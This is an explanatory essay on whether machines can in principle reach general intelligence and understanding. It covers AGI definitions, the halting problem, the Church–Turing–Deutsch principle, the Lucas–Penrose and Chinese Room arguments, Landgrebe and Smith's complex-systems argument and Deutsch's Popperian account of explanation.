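# Theoretical limits on machine understanding and general intelligence

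## What is in dispute, and the ideas needed to follow it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to learn and do the full range of intellectual work that people can. Researchers disagree about whether such a machine is possible, whether present methods lead to one, and whether one already exists. They also disagree about understanding, since on some views a machine might solve every problem that people solve without understanding anything it was doing.

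The physicist David Deutsch is the most confident that general intelligence is possible in a machine. He reasons that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system (the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle) and that a brain is such a system, so a program for general intelligence must exist. He does not think anyone has found it, because he calls people universal explainers, able to create and understand any explanation that anyone could understand, and he doubts that present methods produce that ability. The mathematician Roger Penrose disputes the premise that a computer can simulate every such system. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes his proposal that consciousness may require new physics that no computer can reproduce. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, makes the narrower claim that large language models are a cultural technology,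 like writing or print, which passes on what people already know. Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica, argues that people and machines share a limit, because many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find their outcome with much less work than running them step by step. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford wrote in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims mistake statistical approximation for intelligence.

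John Brockman's *Possible Minds* (2019) collects twenty-five views of AI, including essays by Deutsch, Gopnik, Wolfram and Seth Lloyd, a physicist who has worked on the physical limits of computing. Deutsch blames misconceptions about AGI on misconceptions about human thinking. Gopnik suggests that watching children may give programmers useful hints, which does not imply that machines must fail. The book came out more than three years before ChatGPT, so none of the four was writing about the systems that now dominate the debate.

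### Definitions of AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, reports that Mark Gubrud was an early user of the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and that Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Researchers have since proposed many definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues' *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI that at least matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and measures them by adapting the tests that psychologists give to people. GPT-4 scored 27% on that scale, while GPT-5 scored 57% and was particularly weak in long-term memory.

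Genewein and colleagues ask for roughly the median person's level on most cognitive tasks. Behind this informal bar they put a formal measure that Legg and Marcus Hutter devised, the average performance of an agent π over every task that a computer could pose:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here μ runs over the tasks, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward on task μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. No program can compute the resulting score, but it gives "more intelligent" a meaning that does not depend on comparison with people.

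François Chollet, who designed the ARC series of puzzle tests for AI, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports his complaint that benchmarks measure skill, which enough training data can produce without any general capacity to reason. A system could therefore pass the well-educated adult's examination without meeting Chollet's definition of intelligence.

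Some critics think the attempt to define general intelligence is confused. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so it cannot serve as a standard of generality. Defining AGI without reference to humans also raises problems. Majumdar (2026) points out in *The Relativity of AGI* that if AGI must solve every problem, it must solve some that no program can solve. If the definition includes only problems a machine could solve, its meaning depends entirely on how that set of problems is chosen.

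People also confuse breadth of ability with level of ability. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, George Musser writes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. This distinction lets Agüera y Arcas date AGI to the first machines with language. Joscha Bach, another researcher whom Musser interviewed, wants a system that reasons better than people do after reading far less. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chip maker NVIDIA declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man specified a definition or a test, and no generally accepted empirical test exists.

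### Performance and understanding

Performance means solving problems, while understanding means grasping why something is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a person who can see that it is raining without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. To understand even a small event, such as a spilled cup of coffee, she must connect it with other events, such as a knee jostling the table. The philosopher Robert Nozick added that understanding something involves seeing how it fits among possibilities, including those that did not happen. Someone who understands the spill can say what would have happened if the knee had stayed still. Feeling that one understands something is weak evidence that one does, since conspiracy theories also produce that feeling.

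A correct answer does not prove understanding. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a test that psychologists use to find out whether a child can track another person's beliefs. Someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child must say what that person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5, an early model, passed this test. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the model often failed to adjust its answer. That looks like a memorised pattern, but Pi and colleagues found that many such errors disappeared once they spelled out what a transparent bag lets a person see. This suggests that the model could represent beliefs but lacked a fact about transparent bags.

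Researchers disagree about what would count as understanding in a machine. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from human understanding, which involves a body and experience. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for understanding inside the network. It holds that a model has a concept when an internal feature links the many appearances of one thing, and that it grasps the state of the world when it connects such features and keeps track of changes. It reserves "principled understanding", the kind closest to grasping why, for a model that stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact procedure that connects them.

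Stevan Harnad's symbol-grounding problem, posed in 1990, is a different objection. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains it with the example of a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every symbol leads only to more symbols, and at some point meaning must connect with perception or action. On the strictest version of this view, a system that learns from text alone never acquires meaning, however large it grows. The objection concerns only understanding, so a machine could be open to it and still outperform every human. Even a machine that understood everything would still face problems that no program can solve.

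### Three kinds of limit

The word "cannot" has several meanings in this literature. A *limit in principle* rules out a task for every machine, whatever its program and however much time or energy it has. For example, no machine can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

A machine faces a *limit of resources* when it could do a task only with more time, memory, energy or data than anyone can have. For example, chess is a finite game, so a short program could in theory play it perfectly by following every line of play to the end, but this would take longer than the stars will last.

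A *limit of method* is something that present techniques cannot reach but another program might. The language networks of the early 2010s read a text word by word and compressed everything they had read into a memory of fixed size, so by the end of a novel they had lost the details of its first chapters. Keller and Eisenmann relate that the Transformer, a 2017 design, removed this limit by processing the whole input together.

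An argument may establish one kind of limit while its author or readers take it for another. Even a well-proved limit may be of little help in judging whether a machine could have a particular ability. Genewein and colleagues list limits from logic, physics and the resources that computation requires, all of which would apply to any superintelligence, but concede that it is not easy to tell from the list whether a machine could simulate a full human brain or "cure" ageing.

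### Turing machines and the halting problem

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, a finite number of internal states, and a table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. For example, two rules are enough to add one to a number written as a row of strokes. If the head reads a stroke, it moves right, and if it reads a blank, it writes a stroke and the machine stops. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) explains the same idea using a clerk who follows a book of rules exactly and never runs out of paper.

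The table of rules is a string of symbols, so it can be written on a tape. A single machine can then read the table of any other machine and do whatever that machine would do. Such a machine is called a universal computer. Given the right program and enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Turing concluded that, speed aside, nobody needs to design a new machine for each new task. In the dispute about AGI, a claim about what digital computers can do, speed and memory aside, is therefore a claim about what programs are possible.

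No program can solve certain problems. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input.

1. Suppose that a program H always gives the right answer.
2. Write a new program D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input.
3. If H answers "it stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "it runs for ever", D stops.
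4. Now give D its own text. If D stops, then H must have answered that it runs for ever, and if D runs for ever, then H must have answered that it stops. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

Such a problem is *uncomputable*, meaning that no program solves it, however long it runs. The result rules out a single program that is right in every case, but many cases are easy. For example, the two-rule machine above clearly stops on any finite row of strokes. A program that searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes is a hard case, because it stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is false.

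An *intractable* problem can be solved by a program, but the number of steps grows too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. Suppose that each extra item doubles the work. Ten items take about a thousand steps, twenty take about a million, and a hundred take about 10^30, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second some 40,000 years. A machine twice as fast could handle only one more item in the same time. Unlike uncomputability, which is a limit in principle, intractability is a limit of resources, and there is often a way around it. Genewein and colleagues remark that such bounds often describe the worst case, and that approximate answers can take far less computation.

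### How engineers train a large language model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness"). The network turns each token into a list of numbers, which it adjusts based on the tokens before it. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm shifts the adjustable numbers slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Engineers then train the network further on examples of instructions and good responses. They also use rewards based on human raters' preferences, which make outputs of the preferred sort more likely. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. For mathematical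 and coding problems, a program can often check their results without a human judge, and training strengthens whatever steps led to correct results. The description "it only predicts the next word" thus fits the first stage best. Keller and Eisenmann think it misleads even there, because we can infer little from a simple training target about how a network meets it.

### Turing's child machine

In his 1950 paper, Turing set aside the question "Can machines think?" as too vague and replaced it with a test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He then asked how anyone would write a program to play the game. He estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and that at this rate sixty people might finish in fifty years if none of their work had to be discarded.

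Turing proposed to write a program for a child's mind instead of an adult's, and to educate it. He thought an adult mind was the product of its initial state, its education and its other experience. He hoped that the initial state was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it.

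Part of the education would be reward and punishment: a punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely. Turing saw how little this can convey. If the teacher has no other channel, the pupil cannot receive more information than the total number of rewards and punishments, and a child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. He therefore wanted a language in which the teacher could give orders. (The same arithmetic applies to language models. Prediction supplies a correction at every token, whereas a reward for a finished answer may supply a single number for thousands of them.)

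Turing left open how much to build into the child machine at the start, and allowed that one might include a complete system of logical inference. He also left open whether to begin with something abstract such as chess, or to give the machine good sense organs and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He thought it could do without a body, since Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education needs only some means of communication in both directions. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil, and thought this greatly weakened the old objection that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. He had taught one child machine a few things, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He said that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view.

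### What theory, experiment and discovery can each show

Only theory can establish a limit in principle, because however many machines have failed, the next one might succeed. But a theorem's conclusion is only as secure as its premises, which usually idealise the machine, the task or the physical world in some way that an opponent may reject. A proof that a program exists also does not show how to find it.

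Controlled experiments can fix what a learner has seen and then change one thing at a time, as Ullman did with the bag. They can reveal when a learner gets the right answer in the wrong way, and compare a child and a machine on the same problem. The results directly describe only the systems tested, so a failure in 2023 may reflect a limit of the method then in use or only of one model.

The record of discoveries by machines bears on claims of the form "no machine will ever do this", because one genuine instance refutes such a claim. Showing that an instance is genuine is difficult, since it means establishing that the result is correct and new, and how much of it people supplied. It also matters which machine produced the result. Within days of the claims made for Astra, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow,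 but the AGI Society points out that the proof came from an unreleased model other than Astra. A gap in the record is weaker evidence than a success, because machines may be unable to make that kind of discovery, or people may simply not have set them to try yet.

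## Whether a computer could in principle do what a brain does

Deutsch's case for the possibility of AGI rests on a conjecture about physics, so it does not depend on how well any existing machine performs.

### The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle

In 1936 Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently worked out what a human clerk can calculate by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. Their claim, the Church–Turing thesis, is that a Turing machine can carry out every such calculation. Later writers often credit them with a much stronger claim, that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system, including a brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* objects that Church's and Turing's arguments do not support this second claim, whose truth depends on the laws of physics.

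Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, stated the physical claim as a principle in its own right. It holds that a universal computer, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, including any object on which someone could experiment. "Finite means" requires that only a finite part of the machine changes at each step, in response to the state of a finite part, by a rule that someone could write out in full. A computer perfectly simulates a system if some program makes it produce the same results with the same probabilities, whatever inputs an experimenter prepares and whatever outputs she measures. The definition covers only inputs and outputs, so the simulation may work quite differently inside. A person multiplying on an abacus has little in common with a chip running a flight simulator, but both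 are physical systems that obey the same laws (Quanta Magazine, 2015).

An ordinary Turing machine does not satisfy the principle in classical physics, where a particle's position can take any value in a continuous range. The machine works on finite strings of symbols, and there are too few of these to represent every position exactly. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, whose memory elements can be in combinations of 0 and 1. He argued that it can perfectly simulate any system with a finite number of distinguishable states, even one that constantly exchanges heat with its surroundings, as every real object does. The quantum computer still cannot solve the halting problem, because it computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as Turing's machine. An ordinary computer can simulate it to any desired accuracy, though possibly very slowly.

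Physics gives some reason to think that real objects have finitely many states. If the theory of black holes is right, the region inside a closed surface of area A has at most exp(Ac³/4ħG) distinguishable states, where c is the speed of light, ħ the reduced Planck constant and G the gravitational constant. For a sphere 20 centimetres across, this maximum is a number with about 5 × 10^67 digits.

Applied to the brain, the argument runs as follows.

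1. A brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate every finite physical system.
3. So there is a program that makes a computer respond as that brain would to anything it might see or hear.
4. People do the full range of intellectual work with brains, so a computer running suitable programs of this kind would be an AGI.

Deutsch wrote in an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012) that AGI must be possible because, given enough time and memory, some program can emulate in arbitrarily fine detail whatever the laws of physics require objects to do. But he also wrote that AGI research had made no progress in sixty years.

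### What the argument leaves open

The principle may be false. Deutsch compared it to the conservation of energy, which no single observation can contradict because physicists test such principles only through more specific theories. A theory that contradicted the principle and survived its own tests would refute it. In 1985 he showed that quantum theory is compatible with the principle, but wrote that whether nature obeys it would remain an open question until physicists understood the universe better. In a 2012 essay he was less cautious and treated universality as a consequence of the known laws of physics.

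Turing's proof that no machine can solve the halting problem applies only to machines that work as his do. Extending it to every machine anyone could build requires a premise about physics, such as that nothing can speed up without end. A Turing machine that took one second for its first step, and half as long for each step as for the one before, would complete infinitely many steps within two seconds. It could solve the halting problem for ordinary Turing machines by running a program, writing "stops" if the program stopped, and leaving the answer blank otherwise. Nothing in this description is contradictory, so logic alone does not rule out such a machine.

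A less fanciful candidate is the ordinary equation for waves in three dimensions. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found that it can lead from a computable starting state to behaviour that no Turing machine can simulate, though nobody knows whether such a starting state can occur. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is an open question whether even a weaker form of the principle holds, in which a Turing machine can simulate every finite system to any chosen accuracy. The weaker form would probably be enough for a brain. Thermal noise makes a brain respond a little differently each time it receives the same stimulus, so a simulation with errors smaller than the noise would differ from the brain about as much as the brain's own responses vary. An uncomputable process somewhere in the universe would refute the principle, but it would matter to the question of intelligence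 only if brains used that process to think.

Even if a computer could in principle do what a brain does, someone would still have to find the right program. Knowing that the program exists would not help them find it, just as a novelist gets no help from knowing that the list of all possible texts contains every future novel.

To describe 300 interacting two-state particles exactly, an ordinary computer may need to store 2^300 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Simulating a brain particle by particle on ordinary hardware is therefore infeasible, however much energy is available. A practical program would have to work at a coarser level, perhaps that of neurons, and its designers would need some reason to believe that the finer detail does not matter. Deutsch thinks it implausible that the brain's special abilities come from quantum computation, and reports that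 most researchers in his field agree. If they are right, a coarser description may be enough.

### Gödel's theorem and the Lucas–Penrose argument

Some philosophers and mathematicians think they can refute the argument's conclusion with a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system consists of starting assumptions, or axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if nobody can derive a contradiction in it. For any consistent system that covers simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that it had done so. That would contradict G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which is what G states, so G is true.

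Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that no machine is a complete model of the mind. A machine has finitely many kinds of operation and finitely many built-in assumptions, so one can write them down as the rules and axioms of a formal system. Whatever the machine can produce as true then corresponds to something the system can prove. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a statement G that it cannot produce as true, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.

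An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but the enlarged machine would have a new unprovable statement. Turing had already called such victories petty, since a person beats only one machine at a time. Lucas replied that beating one at a time is enough, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must be able to name a particular machine that equals it, and that machine will be unable to prove its own G.

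Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of Penrose's later version, which is a proof by contradiction. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F together with the statement that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel statement of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that statement, so F does not capture all of my reasoning. Penrose infers that the brain uses some physical process that no computer can simulate, and so rejects the second step of Deutsch's argument. If he were right, computers would be limited in principle. The Institute of Art and Ideas' *Gödel and the nature of the mind*, which judges the argument unsuccessful, explains that no algorithm could then fully simulate human mathematical reasoning.

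Both versions require a person to know more than Gödel's proof establishes. The proof shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and a suitable machine can prove that too. To assert G outright, the person must also know that the system is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If the machine is supposed to model her own mind, she must establish that her own reasoning is consistent. Lucas admitted that there is "no absolute proof" of the machine's consistency, and that one can only examine it and see whether it appears consistent.

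Very good logicians have mistaken inconsistent axioms for consistent ones. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a set of axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the axioms led to a contradiction. A program that modelled a whole mind would be far longer than Frege's axioms and much harder to check for consistency.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* lists consistency first among the objections. Another objection uses a sentence devised by the philosopher C. H. Whiteley, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone, including Lucas, can see that the sentence is true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but nobody concludes from this that his mind is of a different kind from other people's.

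Gödel's theorem also need not apply to every machine. Lucas considered a machine that provisionally adopts unproved statements and drops any that lead to a contradiction. He argued that if it chooses the statements by definite rules, one can treat those rules as a new formal system and find its Gödel sentence. But a machine that asserts some falsehoods before correcting them is not consistent in the sense the theorem requires. The sentences it prints can contradict one another even if the rules that govern its circuits are consistent. People also make mistakes and correct them, so it is hard to see why a machine as capable as a person would have to prove theorems infallibly.

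### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle published another well-known objection in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a stock of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. She matches the shapes against the rule book, copies out the symbols it prescribes and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside believe they are corresponding with a native speaker, yet she does not understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program has nothing that she lacks, because it too only applies rules to symbols according to their shape. He concluded that running a program, of any kind, is not enough for understanding.

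The first reply in *The Chinese Room*, an encyclopedia entry on Searle's argument, is the systems reply. It compares the person in the room to a computer's processor, which nobody thinks understands anything on its own. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of person, rule book and notes. Searle answered that she could memorise the rule book, do all the work in her head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside her, and she still would not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply think this assumes what it is meant to prove. She would have two sets of abilities in one head, and her sincere report, in English, that she understands no Chinese would come from only one of them.

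In another reply, which bears directly on Deutsch's argument, the program simulates every neuron in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle responded by replacing the rule book with a network of water pipes connected like those neurons, and had the person open and close the valves. He thought it obvious that neither the person nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He added that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, holds that some imitations are the real thing, especially when the thing imitated is itself information processing. A simulated addition, for example, gives a real sum. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like a rainstorm or more like addition, and the thought experiment does not settle the question.

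Searle's Chinese room argument does not limit what a machine can do. It assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so it cannot show that a program would answer worse. Searle himself thought that a digital computer could simulate the operations of a brain. In a 1992 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said this was "demonstrably" so because of Church's thesis, though the entry disputes that reason. Even if Searle is right about understanding, a machine could still be an AGI, since AGI is defined by what a machine can learn and do.

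### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025) that AGI is mathematically impossible. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) respond to two objections: that physics guarantees AGI is possible, and that test scores show it is approaching. They are strict materialists and appeal to neither a soul nor new physics. A computer runs algorithms, which implement mathematical models. They argue that if nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system, no amount of computation will reproduce its behaviour.

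They describe the human organism in its surroundings as a complex system. Such a system evolves, never settles into equilibrium, behaves differently in different contexts and has no stable set of possible states. They argue that it is impossible to model because its behaviour is not ergodic.

Take some quantity X that varies over time. One can average it along a single history for a very long time, or average it over all possible histories. For an ergodic process the two averages agree:

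lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average along one history up to time T, as T grows without limit, and E[X] is the average over all histories. An ergodic process does not get stuck in one part of its range, so one long history is a fair sample of everything the process can do. In a non-ergodic process, the long-run average may depend on the starting point or on early chance events, or it may never converge.

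Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about half the time, and one win and one loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Her factor per round is the square root of 0.9, about 0.95, so she loses about 5% a round. If each player starts with $100, the expected wealth after a hundred rounds is about $13,000, but the median is about 50 cents. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and the enormous winnings of a few account for the high average. A player who used the average over all players to predict her own wealth would be badly wrong.

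Landgrebe and Smith then argue that AGI is impossible. A program that learns from examples adjusts itself until its average error on those examples is small. Engineers take this as an estimate of its average error in use, but the estimate is reliable only if the examples and the later cases come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are complex and non-ergodic, so no sample of past behaviour is adequate and the cases met in use will always differ from those in training. They also argue that nobody can write down the right equations by hand. They conclude that an adequate model of human intelligence is impossible, and that no computer can reproduce that intelligence without one.

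They also consider the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. They rightly object that the theorem shows that suitable settings of the network exist, but not that training will find them. They add that it applies to a fixed function, whereas human behaviour keeps changing.

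### Whether non-ergodic processes defeat learning

The gamble is a problem for the argument because it is non-ergodic, yet one sentence describes it completely and any computer can simulate it and work out both averages. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and reply that so simple an example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. But that reply makes the lack of patterns, rather than non-ergodicity, the reason a system cannot be modelled, so they need to show that human behaviour lacks such patterns. They accept that language models capture most of correct syntax, which means that human behaviour has some learnable patterns, and how far these extend is a question for experiment.

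Ergodicity and predictability are different properties. Suppose someone picks one of two bent coins at random and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other 70%. The average over all possible histories is 50%, but no single history has that average, so the process is non-ergodic. A learner who watches a few hundred tosses still knows which coin it is and can predict the long-run frequency very well. Tosses of a fair coin are ergodic, but nobody can predict the next one.

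When the cases a learner meets in use differ from its training examples, the usual mathematical guarantee no longer holds. The learner may still succeed, depending on how the cases differ and what it has learned. For example, a child who learns to add with apples can also add with coins.

Landgrebe and Smith's book also claimed, more specifically, that nobody could begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. ChatGPT appeared the same year the book was published, and Rapaport remarked a few months later that it arguably did generate such responses, although he did not think it understood them. In their new paper, Landgrebe and Smith criticize the tests on which language models score well, but concede that flaws in the tests do not prove that the models lack the ability.

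### Whether the principle answers them

Landgrebe and Smith give three reasons why the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle does not count against their position. First, the principle is a conjecture, as Deutsch himself said. Second, a simulation needs the system's equations and starting state, which for a brain would mean specifying about 10^26 interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Third, they write that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment.

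The last of these is based on a misunderstanding of what Deutsch means by simulation. A perfect simulation in his sense has to respond to every possible input as the original would, including inputs that nobody foresaw, so a recording of one history would not qualify. A perfect simulation of a brain would therefore cope with any new situation that the brain copes with, without having to predict its environment any better than the brain does.

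The equations and the starting state are hard to obtain, and Deutsch's argument does not change that. But Landgrebe and Smith say they do not claim that a complex system's dynamics would be uncomputable once known, and that simulability in principle is compatible with what they call the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. Such unobtainability is a limit of resources or present knowledge, yet their thesis is still that no machine will ever be generally intelligent.

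Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, found the same shift in the book. He separates two meanings of "cannot". It can mean that nobody at present knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, or that no such method is possible. The book asserts the second and gives the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility, but it contains no comparable proof. When it presents its evidence, it says only that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type" of model, or that "existing" mathematics cannot represent them. To rule out future mathematics, it relies on the opinions of eminent physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport answers that people who lived before the invention of calculus could not have imagined it either. He also points out that a textbook on complex systems by Stefan Thurner and colleagues,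 which the book cites, rejects the idea that such systems are beyond understanding and calls them algorithmic.

### Whether an intelligent machine needs a model of a brain

The book's argument also depends on a premise that Deutsch's does not need, that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and its cognitive processes in software. Rapaport thinks this is the wrong target, and compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. He says that one system *simulates* another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs by any means, and *emulates* it if it also goes through the same internal steps. Most AI researchers want at most to simulate human intelligence, and a machine can do that without matching any particular person, as long as it falls within the range of human abilities.

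Landgrebe and Smith argue that the whole system matters because injury, psychiatric illness and drugs that disturb only part of the brain can badly impair thought. This shows that a brain needs its parts, but not that everything intelligent needs the same parts. Aeroplanes fly without feathers, even though a bird with damaged feathers cannot fly. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin, whom Rapaport quotes, made much the same point in 1977, when he said that people still did not understand feathers but could fly.

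Predicting a system is also a different goal from reproducing the kind of behavior it shows. Landgrebe and Smith argue in their book that any approximation of a complex system diverges from reality exponentially. That is a good reason to distrust a forecast of one town's weather on a particular day next year, but a program that gets the day wrong can still produce realistic storms. Similarly, a machine could hold a sensible conversation without being able to predict what any particular person would have said in its place.

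Human development is further evidence that nobody needs to specify 10^26 particles. A human genome contains about three billion letters from a four-letter alphabet, which is less than a gigabyte of information. Deutsch argued in a 2012 essay that since people have general intelligence and apes do not, the information for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. But a genome does nothing without a living cell to read it, and a child without company and experience does not develop normally. Still, evolution produced the genome without a model of the brain, and someone building and teaching Turing's child machine would not need one either.

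Rapaport does not show that any such project will succeed. In 1977 Fredkin could point to aeroplanes that already flew, but in 2023 Rapaport thought that systems such as ChatGPT still lacked a real ability to remember, reason and plan. He accepted that Landgrebe and Smith might be right about statistical learning by itself, and suggested combining it with hand-written rules for common sense or inventing a different form of learning. On that reading, their argument shows at most that statistical learning alone is not enough.

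### How people cope with changing surroundings

Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that people live in the same open and changing world that machines supposedly cannot handle. They write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. But evolution and years of experience have prepared the brain for new situations, and it still makes mistakes.

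The book holds machines to a higher standard than people. It asks that self-driving cars have the reliability of a mathematical proof, which it considers unattainable for complex systems. Rapaport replies that human drivers offer no such reliability, and that the sensible question is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents. Another of the book's examples is a machine that responds to an urgent cry for help with a routine question, but people under pressure do that too.

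An incomplete model may even be an advantage. Rapaport cites the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that every model leaves out most of the world, and that thinking and computing work only because of these omissions. A creature that tried to take everything into account would never act. The pilot of a hot-air balloon, for example, needs to know the temperature and pressure of the air, but knowing the position of every molecule would only distract her.

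Landgrebe and Smith could still argue that brains get by on partial models in some way that computers cannot match. As materialists, they would have to identify the physical process responsible and show that no program can do its job. Penrose at least tries to do this by proposing uncomputable physics. In their paper, Landgrebe and Smith identify nothing in the brain that a program could not imitate if someone knew how it worked.

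## Deutsch's argument that intelligence is the creation of explanations

Deutsch agrees that nobody knows how to write a program that thinks, but in his 2012 essay for the Oxford Martin School he attributes this to a philosophical mistake rather than to the complexity of the brain. He thinks researchers hold a false theory of how people acquire knowledge, and so cannot say what the program would have to do. His own theory comes largely from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, and he uses it to argue for two logically independent conclusions. The first is that no machine could understand anything that people are in principle unable to understand, and the second is that nobody will produce an AGI by training a program towards a fixed objective.

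### Conjecture, criticism and the seasons

Popper held that people arrive at theories by guessing, not by extracting them from observations. They look for mistakes in their guesses by argument and experiment, and replace the guesses that fail. In his 2009 talk *A new way to explain explanation*, Deutsch supports this view by pointing to the gap between what scientists see and what they conclude. For example, the clinching evidence that space-time is curved was a photograph of an eclipse, with a dot in one place rather than another. Nothing in the photograph looks like curved space-time, so somebody had to think of curvature before the dot's position could count for or against it.

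Deutsch argues that testability is not enough to make a theory scientific, because bad theories can also make testable predictions, such as that the sun will go out next Tuesday. He also requires a good explanation. An explanation is a claim about unseen things that accounts for what people see. A good one is hard to vary, which means that nobody can easily change its details and still account for the facts. Deutsch told the investor Naval Ravikant that Popper had not concentrated enough on explanation as the purpose of science.

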